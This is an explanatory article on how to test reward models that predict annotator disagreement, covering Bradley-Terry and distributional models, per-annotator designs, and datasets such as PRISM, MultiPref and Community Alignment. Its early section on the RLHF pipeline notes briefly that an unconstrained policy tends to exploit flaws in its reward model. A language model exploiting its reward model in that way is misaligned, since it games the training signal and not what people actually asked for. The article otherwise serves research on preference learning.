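# Testing reward models that predict disagreement against data from individual annotators

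## What a disagreement-aware reward model predicts, and the two questions a test must answer

A reward model scores responses to prompts. Developers train it on human judgments, then use its scores to train a second model, usually the language model behind a chatbot. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most reward models return one number per response, which averages over the people who gave the judgments. Some newer ones return a spread of scores, a forecast of how a vote would split, or an estimate of what one particular person would say. To test such a model, a researcher needs data that record each person's judgment separately, and must also examine the language model trained with its scores.

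### From preference pairs to a policy

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual pipeline in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good answers that people wrote. Then they collect comparisons, because most people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. A preference pair is one prompt with two answers, which one or more annotators compare. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback on many language models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers Jacob Zuma; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The user prefers the second answer.

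The reward model is often a pretrained language model whose final layer developers have swapped for one that produces a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and response y. Nobody observes this number directly, so training has to infer it from the choices. The standard link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Adding ten to every reward doesn't change the predictions, because they depend only on the differences between rewards.

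In the third stage the reward model trains the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution π over responses. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is the KL coefficient β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model π_ref. This penalty is there because reward models have flaws, and an unconstrained policy tends to exploit them. A smaller β means stronger optimization of the reward. The annotators influence this objective only through r(x, y), so their disagreement has no effect on the policy unless it changes r(x, y).

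### Six votes to four

Suppose ten people compare responses A and B, and six choose A. Many pipelines store the majority vote as the label, so this pair gets the same label as one where all ten chose A, and the reward model receives the same training signal from both. The Bradley-Terry loss on that label keeps falling as the predicted probability that A is preferred approaches 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty even though four of the ten people chose B.

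Keeping all ten labels is better. The best-fitting probability is then 0.6, which corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The 0.6 is the vote share (also called a soft label), the fraction of an item's annotators who chose a given response. But Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that a Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the margin between two rewards. A gap of 0.41 fits equally well whether six people find A far better and four find B far better, or all ten find A slightly better and choose a little erratically.

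That is the best case, on pairs the model has already seen. On new pairs, it must predict from the text alone which ones will divide annotators, and *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary reward models do this badly. One of the paper's models was trained on the combined scores in HelpSteer2, a dataset in which several annotators rate each response on a five-point scale. It scored the chosen response 1.57 points above the rejected one when annotators agreed, and still 1.34 points above when they held significant preferences in opposite directions. The paper's models trained on every individual label also gave split pairs margins similar to those for high-agreement pairs.

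Votes also don't record how much each person cares. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, illustrate this with an imagined assistant for college applicants, most of whom are well off. Most of these users would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The learned reward for mentioning the grant therefore falls, although the rich students gain very little from the omission and the poor ones lose a great deal. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats the alternatives and does not depend on how strongly people prefer it.

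### Four kinds of output

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists three assumptions in the standard pipeline: each person has a preference, the annotation task captures it, and aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. Disagreement-aware reward models drop the third assumption but mostly keep the first two. They differ in what they output instead of a single reward score.

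The simplest replacement is a mean and a variance for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat the value of response A as a normal distribution with mean μ_A and standard deviation σ_A, which gives

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The claim about the world is that people's valuations of a response scatter around a centre, and that some responses scatter them more widely than others. This spread is different from the uncertainty that comes from having too little data, and it would remain with infinitely many comparisons. It stands for what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, meaning anything that affects the judgment but is missing from the model's input. Who the annotator is counts as hidden context, but so do plain inconsistency and a change in the instructions, so a large variance is not yet evidence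 of differing opinions.

Describing rewards with a mean and variance also has two other limitations. Fang and colleagues show that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all predicted preferences unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine the size of the spread. A normal distribution also has only one peak, so if some people like a response and others dislike it, the peak falls in the middle, at a score few people would give. In HelpSteer2's repeated helpfulness ratings, Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, found both low and high scores for the same response in about 24% of cases, though some of those gaps will be due to chance because each response has only a few ratings.

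A distribution over rating levels or votes avoids that. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier that gives the probability of each of the five HelpSteer2 ratings, so it can predict many ones, many fives and few threes. Wang and colleagues' model has no fixed levels. It turns random noise into a reward step by step, and repeated draws build up a distribution of whatever shape fits the data. Like models that predict a mean and variance, both are distributional reward models, but they predict proportions, for instance that 30% of annotators would give this response a five.

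The proportion of annotators who gave each rating to each response doesn't determine how many prefer one response to the other. Suppose half the annotators rate A at five and half at one, and the same holds for B. The annotators who gave A a five may also have given B a five, in which case every annotator is indifferent between the two. Or they may have given B a one, in which case half the annotators prefer A and half prefer B. Zhang and colleagues face a version of this problem in their mean-and-variance model. During training, they add a correlation between the two rewards, estimated from the share of annotators who called the pair a tie.

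Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train an ensemble of weighted reward functions. They aim for pairwise calibration, which means that for each preference pair, the weighted share of functions that favour a response should match the share of annotators who do. Five equally weighted functions would match the six-to-four pair if three favoured A and two favoured B. They measure error as the average squared difference between the two shares, and prove that an ensemble whose size is proportional to 1/ε can reduce it to ε. Each function ranks all responses consistently, so their claim is that a few coherent viewpoints can account for the votes.

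The votes do not support reading the ensemble's members as real factions. If a second pair, C against D, also splits six to four, the six people who chose A may be the same six who chose C, or as few as two people may have chosen both. An ensemble could match the vote shares either way. Halpern and colleagues note that without annotator identities, infinitely many mixtures fit the same data, and they aim only to find one that fits. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes another approach, in which researchers cluster annotators by demographics or past choices and fit one reward function to each cluster.

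A per-annotator reward model gives the most detailed output. It predicts each person's judgment from an identifier, a profile or some of their earlier ratings. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys the designs that language researchers have used for labels such as toxicity. Some give every annotator a separate output layer on top of a shared network, and others learn a vector of numbers for each annotator. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents a person's reward as a weighted sum of shared base functions and fits the weights from a few examples. All of these designs assume that something about a person is stable enough to carry over from one prompt to the next. Averaging the individual predictions gives a vote share, from which the individual predictions can't be recovered.

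How much a per-annotator model can express depends on its form. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) gives each rater j a personal slope and offset on a shared reward: predicted score = α_j · r + β_j. This corrects for some people using more of the scale than others, a difference that a pooled model averages away. But as long as every slope is positive, the model ranks the responses in the same order for every rater. It can therefore get all the individual scores nearly right and still be unable to represent two people who want opposite answers. Cai and colleagues' weights can reverse the order. If one base function favours brevity and another favours detail, two people with different weights may rank the same pair differently.

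### Two ways to get 0.5

The different outputs matter most on evenly split pairs. A predicted preference of 0.5 may describe people who do not care which response they get, or two equal-sized groups with strong opposing preferences. A developer needs to tell these cases apart because always giving response A is fine for indifferent users, but gives half of a divided group the response they strongly disfavor.

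Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no statistical test on anonymous forced choices, however many votes there are, can reliably distinguish any two of three populations that each split 50/50. In the first, everybody answers at random. In the second, half always choose A and half always choose B. In the third, nobody has a preference, but the form requires an answer, so people toss a coin. Asking each person the same question twice identifies the second population, because only its members consistently repeat their answers. An option to abstain identifies the people who have no preference.

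A reward model trained only on such votes inherits the ambiguity, whatever its format. When two means are equal, the mean-and-variance formula gives 0.5 for any variances, so an evenly split pair gives the model no information about spread, and it needs other evidence. Zhang and colleagues use graded labels, under which a wide spread predicts many significant preferences in both directions and a narrow one predicts ties. Fang and colleagues add two coarse quality labels for each response. Halpern and colleagues assume that no reward function rates two responses equally, so their ensemble can match an even split only by putting half the weight on functions that favour A and half on functions that favour B, whether people are indifferent or divided into two opposed groups. A per-annotator model can at least express the difference, by predicting 0.5 for everyone if people are indifferent, or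 near 1 for half of them and near 0 for the rest if they are divided.

### Two questions

The first question in testing a disagreement-aware reward model is whether its predictions match what individual raters said. Depending on the model's output, the test compares a predicted distribution with the ratings an item received, a predicted vote share with the actual votes, or a predicted judgment with the one a specific rater gave.

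The second question is whether the policy, the language model trained on these predictions, shows a corresponding range of opinion. A test should measure the policy's stance distribution, which is how often its answers to a prompt, or a set of prompts, take each possible position. Transfer is the degree to which accurate disagreement predictions in the reward model lead to a matching stance distribution in the policy. Not every developer wants a match. Halpern and colleagues describe systems that sample viewpoints in proportion to their weight, as well as systems that present several views in one answer or let the user pick one. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the predictions to find divisive examples and remove them or handle them separately.

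A reward model can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose a prompt asks whether a city should ban cars from its centre, and 60% of annotators prefer the answer in favour to the answer against. A Bradley-Terry model that predicts 0.6 is exactly right, but it gives the answer in favour a slightly higher reward, and with a small enough β the optimal policy gives that answer nearly every time. Predicting a variance as well doesn't change this if training uses only the mean, and Wang and colleagues did reduce their sampled rewards to a mean before training a policy. They then scored that policy on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, which measure the general quality of a chatbot's answers but not the range of opinions in them. Even Halpern and colleagues, who train a separate policy for each reward function, define calibration by how the reward functions rank responses, and treat this as a tractable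 proxy for the policies' behaviour.

The second test cannot replace the first either. A policy trained with a very large β stays close to the starting model and keeps that model's mix of opinions. That mix might happen to resemble the annotators' even if the reward model predicts their disagreements badly.

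## Choosing a dataset that keeps individual raters

In some datasets that record individual judgments, several people rate the same responses. Their votes can test a predicted distribution or split, but may reveal little about any one rater. In other datasets, each person rates many items that nobody else rated. These can test whether a model predicts a particular person's next judgment, but not whether it predicts how raters divide on an item. A few newer datasets have both shared items and many judgments per person, but they usually cover fewer items or a different kind of judgment.

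### Several people on the same responses

MultiPref contains about 10,000 preference pairs from 5,323 prompts. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strongly people prefer one response to another, reports a total of 227 annotators, an average of roughly 180 judgments each. About 26% of the judgments are ties. Halpern and colleagues drop ties before computing vote shares, so if two people prefer A and two have no preference, the pair counts as a unanimous vote for A.

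In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and several other qualities. They didn't compare responses directly, so Zhang and colleagues infer each person's preference by subtracting their score for one response from their score for the other. Zhang and colleagues treat a difference of one point as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. They count 12,000 pairs. Halpern and colleagues list 21,000, but that is probably the number of responses, since they also list about 11,000 prompts with two responses each.

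Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) point out in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that the first release of HelpSteer2 gave only mean scores and that the individual annotations came later. The first release can't be used to test predictions of disagreement, because a mean of 3 could come from three scores of 3 or from scores of 2, 3 and 4.

Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, meaning that annotators chose opposite responses and at least one of them held more than a slight preference. Not all of this is difference of opinion. The main weakness of both datasets is the small number of votes per pair. Four people can only produce vote shares of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so a model that correctly predicts 0.6 for the wider population will still miss the recorded share. Halpern and colleagues also use comparisons of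 summaries of Reddit posts, with 7.6 raters per pair on average, but only 3,217 of these pairs have more than one rater.

### PRISM

PRISM is the best-known dataset in which each person rated their own set of items. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people for it in late 2023 through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). They were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. The British and American samples, of about 300 people each, roughly match the census on age, gender and ethnicity.

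Participants first filled in a survey about their background and their use of language models. They described their values in their own words, wrote instructions for an ideal AI, and rated the importance of various AI behaviours from 0 to 100. These ratings are the only part of PRISM in which all 1,500 people judged the same statements about AI behaviour. Most people wanted factual answers (the mean was 89), but opinions on whether a model should reflect their own values varied widely around a mean of 54.

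Then 1,396 of the participants talked to language models. Kirk and colleagues asked each person for six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community or country. The participant wrote the opening prompt, up to four of 21 models answered it, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The interface recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people wouldn't anchor on their earlier scores. The top-rated model continued the conversation and gave two answers to rate at each later turn. These later pairs are less useful for studying disagreement because both answers come from the same model and tend to be alike.

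The resulting dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored responses, each linked to the participant's profile by a pseudonymous identifier. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the participants two years later and linked their new ratings to the same profiles, so researchers can also follow individuals over time.

Because participants rated answers to their own prompts, almost no response has a second rater. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues searched for exceptions and found 40 cases in which at least two people scored exactly the same answer to the same prompt. Only two people rated the answer in 26 of these cases, and the most raters for any answer was eight. The 40 cases contain roughly 110 of the 68,371 scores. Many of the cases are greetings, although three concern religion. The highest and lowest scores for the same answer were 35 points apart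 on average. When one person received the same answer twice, their scores differed by about 6 points on average, but this is a weak comparison because they usually saw both copies side by side.

Looser matching finds more overlap, but that overlap is harder to interpret. Fourteen people asked whether God exists, half of them religious and half not, but each saw answers from a random selection of models. Two people asked which religion is best and received almost the same refusal, but one scored it 67 and the other 90. They may have disagreed about the refusal or used the slider differently. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues also warn that people chose their own prompts, so those who asked a given question are not a random sample.

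Each answer in PRISM was scored by only one person, so a researcher who wants item-level disagreement has to infer it. A per-annotator reward model trained on PRISM can estimate how the other 1,395 people would have scored an answer, but the estimates can't be checked because those people never scored it. Researchers can use PRISM to test predictions of a known annotator's scores on new prompts, and predictions for held-out annotators, whose judgments were all excluded from the training data.

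Even in that test, a reward model can score well on PRISM partly by recognizing the style of popular language models, without learning much about the person doing the rating. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained ordinary reward models on PRISM and studied which features of a preference pair explained how well the reward models did on it. The strongest feature was which language model had written each response.

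Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, criticize PRISM for leaning heavily towards Western and highly educated people. They note that over 65% of its participants are white and over 40% come from Britain or the United States. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues acknowledge the skew, and a researcher can reduce it by using fewer of the British and American participants. But that doesn't help in regions with thin coverage, such as the Middle East, where 94% of the participants are from Israel.

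Agarwal and colleagues also object that PRISM records preferences between generic assistant responses and does not isolate the cultural values behind them. This matters for testing transfer because someone may prefer an answer about abortion for its length or politeness, so people can disagree about the answer without disagreeing about abortion. PLURAL itself uses language models to turn answers to an international values survey into about 500,000 preference pairs. The values come from people, but nobody judged the responses, so PLURAL can't replace human ratings in a test of a reward model.

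PRISM-X is a follow-up to PRISM, but *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, a 2024 paper by Aakanksha and colleagues, is separate work. A long-established program for verifying probabilistic systems is also called PRISM. Searching for the dataset's full title avoids most mix-ups.

### Why identifiers matter

Suppose 100 people judge two preference pairs. In one pair, the first answer supports school uniforms and the second opposes them. In the other, the first answer supports banning phones at school and the second opposes a ban. Both pairs split 50 to 50. Two very different populations could produce those votes:

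| Choices | Two consistent camps | Unrelated splits |
|---|---|---|
| For uniforms, for the phone ban | 50 | 25 |
| For uniforms, against the phone ban | 0 | 25 |
| Against uniforms, for the phone ban | 0 | 25 |
| Against uniforms, against the phone ban | 50 | 25 |

A person's view on uniforms perfectly predicts their view on phones if there are two camps, and doesn't predict it at all if the splits are unrelated, but both vote shares are 0.5 in either population. An ensemble of two equally weighted reward functions, one that favours both rules and one that opposes both, therefore has zero pairwise calibration error in both populations. If a developer trains one policy on each function and lets people choose, everybody in the population with camps can find a policy that matches their views. In the other population, 50 of the 100 people will disagree with each policy on one of the two questions.

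Halpern and colleagues call this limit non-identifiability, and it is why they don't try to recover the real groups behind anonymous votes. Collecting more anonymous votes would only give a more precise estimate of the same 0.5, but with rater identifiers a researcher can count how many people fall in each row of the table.

The same people must have judged both pairs, though. If MultiPref's four raters per pair were random draws from the pool of 227, any two pairs would share about 0.07 raters on average (4 × 4 / 227). Most combinations of two pairs would have no raters in common, so a claim about camps in MultiPref would depend on a model that pools evidence from many pairs. The problem is worse in PRISM, where everybody has an identifier but hardly anybody rated the same answers.

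Identifiers also let researchers keep all of a person's judgments out of training. Verhoeven and colleagues split their data by user to do this. If a random split puts some of a person's ratings in training and others in the test set, the test doesn't measure how the model would do on somebody new.

### Community Alignment

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset that has both items judged by many people and many choices from individual annotators. Its 3,603 annotators, from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, made 233,319 choices, each time picking the best of four responses. About two thirds of the choices are in languages other than English. The median annotator made 67 choices, compared with 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, more than twice the number of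 votes per item in MultiPref or HelpSteer2.

The candidate responses also differ from those developers usually collect, which come from sampling repeatedly from one or more language models and often take the same position. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested this kind of sampling on everyday prompts, using a language model to judge the values in each response. On average, only 15% of sets of four ordinary samples included a response with traditional values. If all four responses to someone who has lost a relative offer secular comfort, the votes cannot show that some people would have preferred a religious answer.

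The paper's solution is to have one model, instructed to represent diverse values, write several responses together. This raised the share of sets that included a traditional response to 60%. In Community Alignment, three of the four opening candidates came from this method and the fourth was an ordinary response. The paper reports that models learned differing values better from such candidates than from PRISM's original responses.

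The candidate answers in Community Alignment were chosen to differ, so they probably divide people more often than a chatbot's ordinary answers do. The dataset is well suited to testing whether a reward model can predict disagreement, but its disagreement rate is a poor estimate of how often real users would disagree.

Asking raters to pick the best of four responses also complicates pairwise tests. Suppose that of ten raters, four pick A, two pick B, three pick C and one picks D. Only the six who picked A or B have shown a preference between those two, because someone who picked C or D may have ranked A and B either way. Comparing the model's predicted shares for all four responses with the actual 40, 20, 30 and 10% is safer because it uses every vote.

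How annotators are recruited can also affect the data. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from Community Alignment annotators with at most a secondary school education. Nearly all of these annotators came from a second wave of recruitment, so the apparent effect of education may be partly due to how they were recruited.

### Shared items outside preference data

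Other datasets have many raters per item but don't record which answer each rater prefers. In DICES, which Aroyo and colleagues released in 2023, several people with recorded demographics judge the safety of the same chatbot conversation. It suits a model that predicts safety ratings, but it provides little evidence about which of two harmless answers people would prefer.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) has the most complete set of judgments. Its 100 raters each scored the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximum harm), which gives 15,000 ratings with no gaps and lets a researcher check for camps by direct counting. The raters also answered questionnaires about their values, moral views and empathy. To find prompts that would divide people, Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each of 5,692 seed prompts, from harmless to clearly harmful, and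 used a search algorithm to select 150, mostly from the middle of the range. However, the raters saw only prompts, so a reward model that scores responses would need a new output and further training before it could be tested on this data.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on learning from disagreement that uses four text datasets. All four include annotator identifiers, and entrants could predict the distribution of labels, each annotator's own label, or both.

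The largest is MultiPICo, in which people decide whether a reply on social media is ironic. It has 18,778 items in nine languages, with 2 to 21 raters per item from a pool of 506 people. The Conversational Sarcasm Corpus has 7,036 items, and 4 to 6 people rated the sarcasm of each on a six-point scale. The other two have 500 pairs each. In the paraphrase collection, the same four people scored how close two questions are in meaning, from −5 to 5. The pair "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" received scores of −1, −3, 5 and 4. In VariErr NLI, four people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and could give more than one label.

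These collections are good for comparing methods of predicting disagreement because they are public and share a format. They are weaker evidence about reward models, since judging irony is a different task from choosing between two pieces of advice. The two small collections also can't show much about held-out annotators, because leaving out one person removes a quarter of the annotators.

### Annotators that are reward models

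PersonalLLM has 263,256 preference pairs with ten votes on each, but the votes come from ten existing reward models rather than people. Halpern and colleagues include it to try their method on a much larger set of annotations.

Using reward models as annotators makes the test easier. Halpern and colleagues' theory assumes that a reward function can reproduce each annotator's preferences. PersonalLLM's annotators meet this assumption by construction, but people may not, because they get tired, change their minds or apply different standards to different topics. The ten models may also disagree because of quirks in their training, and such disagreements need not resemble any between human groups. Good results on PersonalLLM therefore show that a method can recover a mixture of reward functions when one exists, but not that human opinion is such a mixture or that the method would recover it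 from a handful of noisy votes.

### Matching the dataset to the test

The averages per person in the table are total judgments divided by the number of people, so individual records may be longer or shorter.

| Dataset | Size | Raters per item | Record of each person | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | About 10,000 preference pairs | 4 | 227 people, about 180 judgments each | Vote shares |
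| HelpSteer2 | About 11,000 pairs | 3–5 | Scores for both responses in a pair | Rating distributions |
| PRISM | 68,371 scored responses | 1, with 40 exceptions | 1,396 people, median 19 comparisons | Individual judgments |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 choices among four responses | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | 3,603 people, median 67 choices | Vote shares and individual judgments |
| DICES | Chatbot conversations | Several | Demographics | Safety ratings |
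| PluriHarms | 150 prompts | 100 | 100 people, 150 ratings each | Harm ratings and camps |
| MultiPICo | 18,778 exchanges | 2–21 | 506 people, about 186 labels each | Comparing methods |
| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus | 7,036 exchanges | 4–6 | 872 people, about 37 ratings each | Comparing methods |
| Paraphrase collection | 500 question pairs | 4 | 4 people, 500 scores each | Comparing methods |
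| VariErr NLI | 500 sentence pairs | Up to 4 | 4 people, about 480 labels each | Comparing methods |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 pairs | 10 reward models | No people | Checking a method on artificial votes |

The choice of dataset should start from what the reward model predicts. For vote shares, the shared prompts in Community Alignment give the most human votes per item, while MultiPref covers more prompts with fewer votes on each. HelpSteer2 suits a model that predicts a distribution of ratings. Community Alignment and PRISM are best for a per-annotator model, which requires annotator identifiers and many ratings from each person. For such a model, the researcher should hold out whole people as well as prompts. Claims about camps of annotators require the same people to rate the same items, as in PluriHarms. If the researcher also plans to train a policy and measure its stance distribution,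 the candidate responses must take different positions. Community Alignment is the better choice for this, and PRISM's conversations on controversial subjects can supply new prompts for testing the policy.

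## How much of the recorded disagreement is stable opinion

Two annotators may choose opposite responses for at least four reasons. They may have lasting differences in values or taste, such as when one reliably prefers short answers and the other long ones. They may have read an ambiguous prompt differently. One may be inconsistent, and would have chosen the other response on another day. Or one may have made an error, such as missing a false statement.

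All four reasons produce the same split vote, but they have different implications for a tester. A per-annotator reward model can learn a lasting difference between annotators, and a developer may want the policy to reflect it. No model can reliably predict the choice of somebody who would choose differently tomorrow. A distributional reward model can still predict how often such choices split, and will score well for it, but a policy that reproduced the split would be copying indecision. If the prompt was ambiguous, the policy may do better to ask the user what they meant. A tester who doesn't know how common each reason is can't tell whether a low score comes from a weak model or unpredictable data, or whether a high score reflects opinion at all.

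### Mostly style

Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, and looked for the causes. The split was sharper in 11% and 15% of all pairs, respectively, where annotators significantly preferred opposite responses. The HelpSteer2 figures include pairs that the standard release omits because annotators disagreed too much, so a tester who downloads that release will find less disagreement.

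They read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes for the disagreement. Three of them then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to check whether they applied the categories consistently. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. These values are moderate, partly because two labellers counted as agreeing only if they picked exactly the same set of causes.

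| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists or headings in a comparison of two hot pot styles | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | A simpler or more technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
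| Underspecified prompt | Asked to act as a database server, one response describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Refusal against refusal | Two ways of rejecting a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Whether to describe physical punishment for a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Compliance against refusal | Ideas for a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
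| Errors | A false statement about an algorithm | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because one pair can have several causes. With samples this small, the larger figures could be off by ten points or more.

Much of this disagreement has little to do with opinion in the ordinary sense. A policy that reflected disagreement about verbosity would vary the length of its answers but could take the same position every time. Disagreements about refusals are closer to disagreements about values, but they are rare in the HelpSteer2 sample. A tester who wants to know how often a policy takes each position should therefore report the reward model's results separately for pairs whose responses take different positions.

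Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from annotator errors. Their taxonomy shows that most diverging pairs differ in some way that a reasonable person could care about, but without repeated judgments, the analysis couldn't check whether the annotators did care. People who are indifferent to length, for example, will also split by chance over a long and a short answer.

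### How far raters agree

Agreement between annotators is low in both datasets. Zhang and colleagues report a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

Almost no response in PRISM was rated by more than one person. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) collected new ratings for 100 exchanges from the PRISM conversations in which participants could talk about anything, after screening out offensive or distressing content. About nine new people read and rated the two responses in each exchange, while another group heard them as audio. For text, the reliability of a single rating was 0.24, which means that about a quarter of the variation in scores came from differences between the responses. The rest combines differences in how harshly people rate, differences in taste, and chance.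 The average of the nine ratings had a reliability of 0.74.

The exchanges were innocuous, so controversy can't explain this low agreement. But Broukhim and colleagues measured agreement between people, which alone doesn't show how much of the disagreement would persist if each person rated the same exchanges again.

### The argument that many ratings are not preferences

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that researchers should establish how much of the disagreement is stable opinion before deciding how to combine or represent annotators' views. They draw on survey research, beginning with Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Some respondents have no opinion but answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Others form a preference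 on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind.

They sort ratings into four types: non-attitudes, where no preference exists; constructed preferences, which depend on the moment; measurement artifacts, such as misunderstanding the task; and genuine preferences. They also warn that consistent ratings aren't enough to show a genuine preference. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both can apply their own reading consistently, and their disagreement would still be about what the question means, not about values.

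Ghafouri and colleagues report 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person gave different scores to an identical prompt and response from the same language model. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points on the 100-point scale, with a mean gap of 35. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They relied on their own judgment of whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content, and as expected from that method, they classified all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes.

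These cases show that large inconsistencies happen, but not how often. Ghafouri and colleagues started with 136 pairs of ratings in which one annotator had scored similar content at least 15 points apart. Requiring identical prompts left 135 pairs, then requiring identical responses left 65, and requiring the same model left 44. The initial selection excluded repeats with smaller gaps, which an inconsistency rate would need in its denominator. They acknowledge that their selection can't provide a base rate.

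Some of the 44 may not be repeats over time either. Several of the prompts, such as a message thanking the model for its advice, clearly come from the middle of a conversation, where PRISM participants see two samples from the same model. When the replies are short, the two samples can be identical, and the person then scored both copies in the same turn.

Kirk and colleagues also found 44 cases when they searched PRISM's duplicates, but they set no minimum gap. The median gap was one point, and three quarters of the gaps were 6.25 points or less. People saw most of the copies side by side, which probably made them look more consistent than they are.

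Ghafouri and colleagues report a much higher figure in an appendix, where the scores in about 55% of matched PRISM pairs differ by at least 15 points. The pool has 26,582 exact matches, far too many to be repeated answers. The pairs appear to be matched on prompt alone. PRISM's participants normally scored several different answers to each prompt, so most of those gaps probably reflect ordinary preferences between answers.

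The paper's analysis of PluriHarms does have a proper denominator. It uses three pairs of prompts that one researcher judged to make the same request in different words. Of 281 comparisons between a rater's scores for the two prompts in a pair, 71% were within 15 points and 17% were more than 30 points apart. However, the raters may not have considered the prompts equivalent. They gave one of two prompts about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems an average score of 80 and the other 65, which suggests that many of them saw a real difference.

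### The argument that patterned disagreement is signal

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) treats disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, and as signal when the task requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Researchers should therefore remove disagreement about how often a name appears in a document, because the count has one right answer, but keep the whole distribution of judgments about whether a sentence is sexist, because that question has no single right answer.

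They also warn against forcing people to agree. In one study of television violence, strict coding rules led annotators to agree closely, but the annotators put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a result few viewers would accept.

Choosing between two chatbot answers is usually a subjective task in Kraus and Kroll's sense. But they concede that subjective tasks contain noise too, so classifying the task doesn't show how much of a particular disagreement is opinion. They expect real differences to correlate with where people live and who they are. Finding such a correlation is useful evidence of real differences, but people of the same age, country and religion can also have lasting differences in taste.

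Systematic disagreement can also come from something other than opinion. Broukhim and colleagues found that raters favoured whichever response they saw second. If different people see the responses in different orders, this produces systematic disagreement unrelated to their views. Habits in using the scale can do the same. Eight PRISM participants scored the greeting "Hello! How can I assist you today?" anywhere from 21 to 100, and some of them may simply be harsh raters.

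Removing inconsistent annotators carries the opposite risk. Ghafouri and colleagues found that doing so in PluriHarms changed the majority judgment of harm on 18.6% of prompts. But they measured inconsistency by how widely a person's scores varied across different prompts on the same theme, relative to a baseline for that person. Someone who judges each prompt on its details will vary more than someone who condemns a whole theme, so the filter may remove considered opinions along with the noise. The annotators it tends to keep also rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average.

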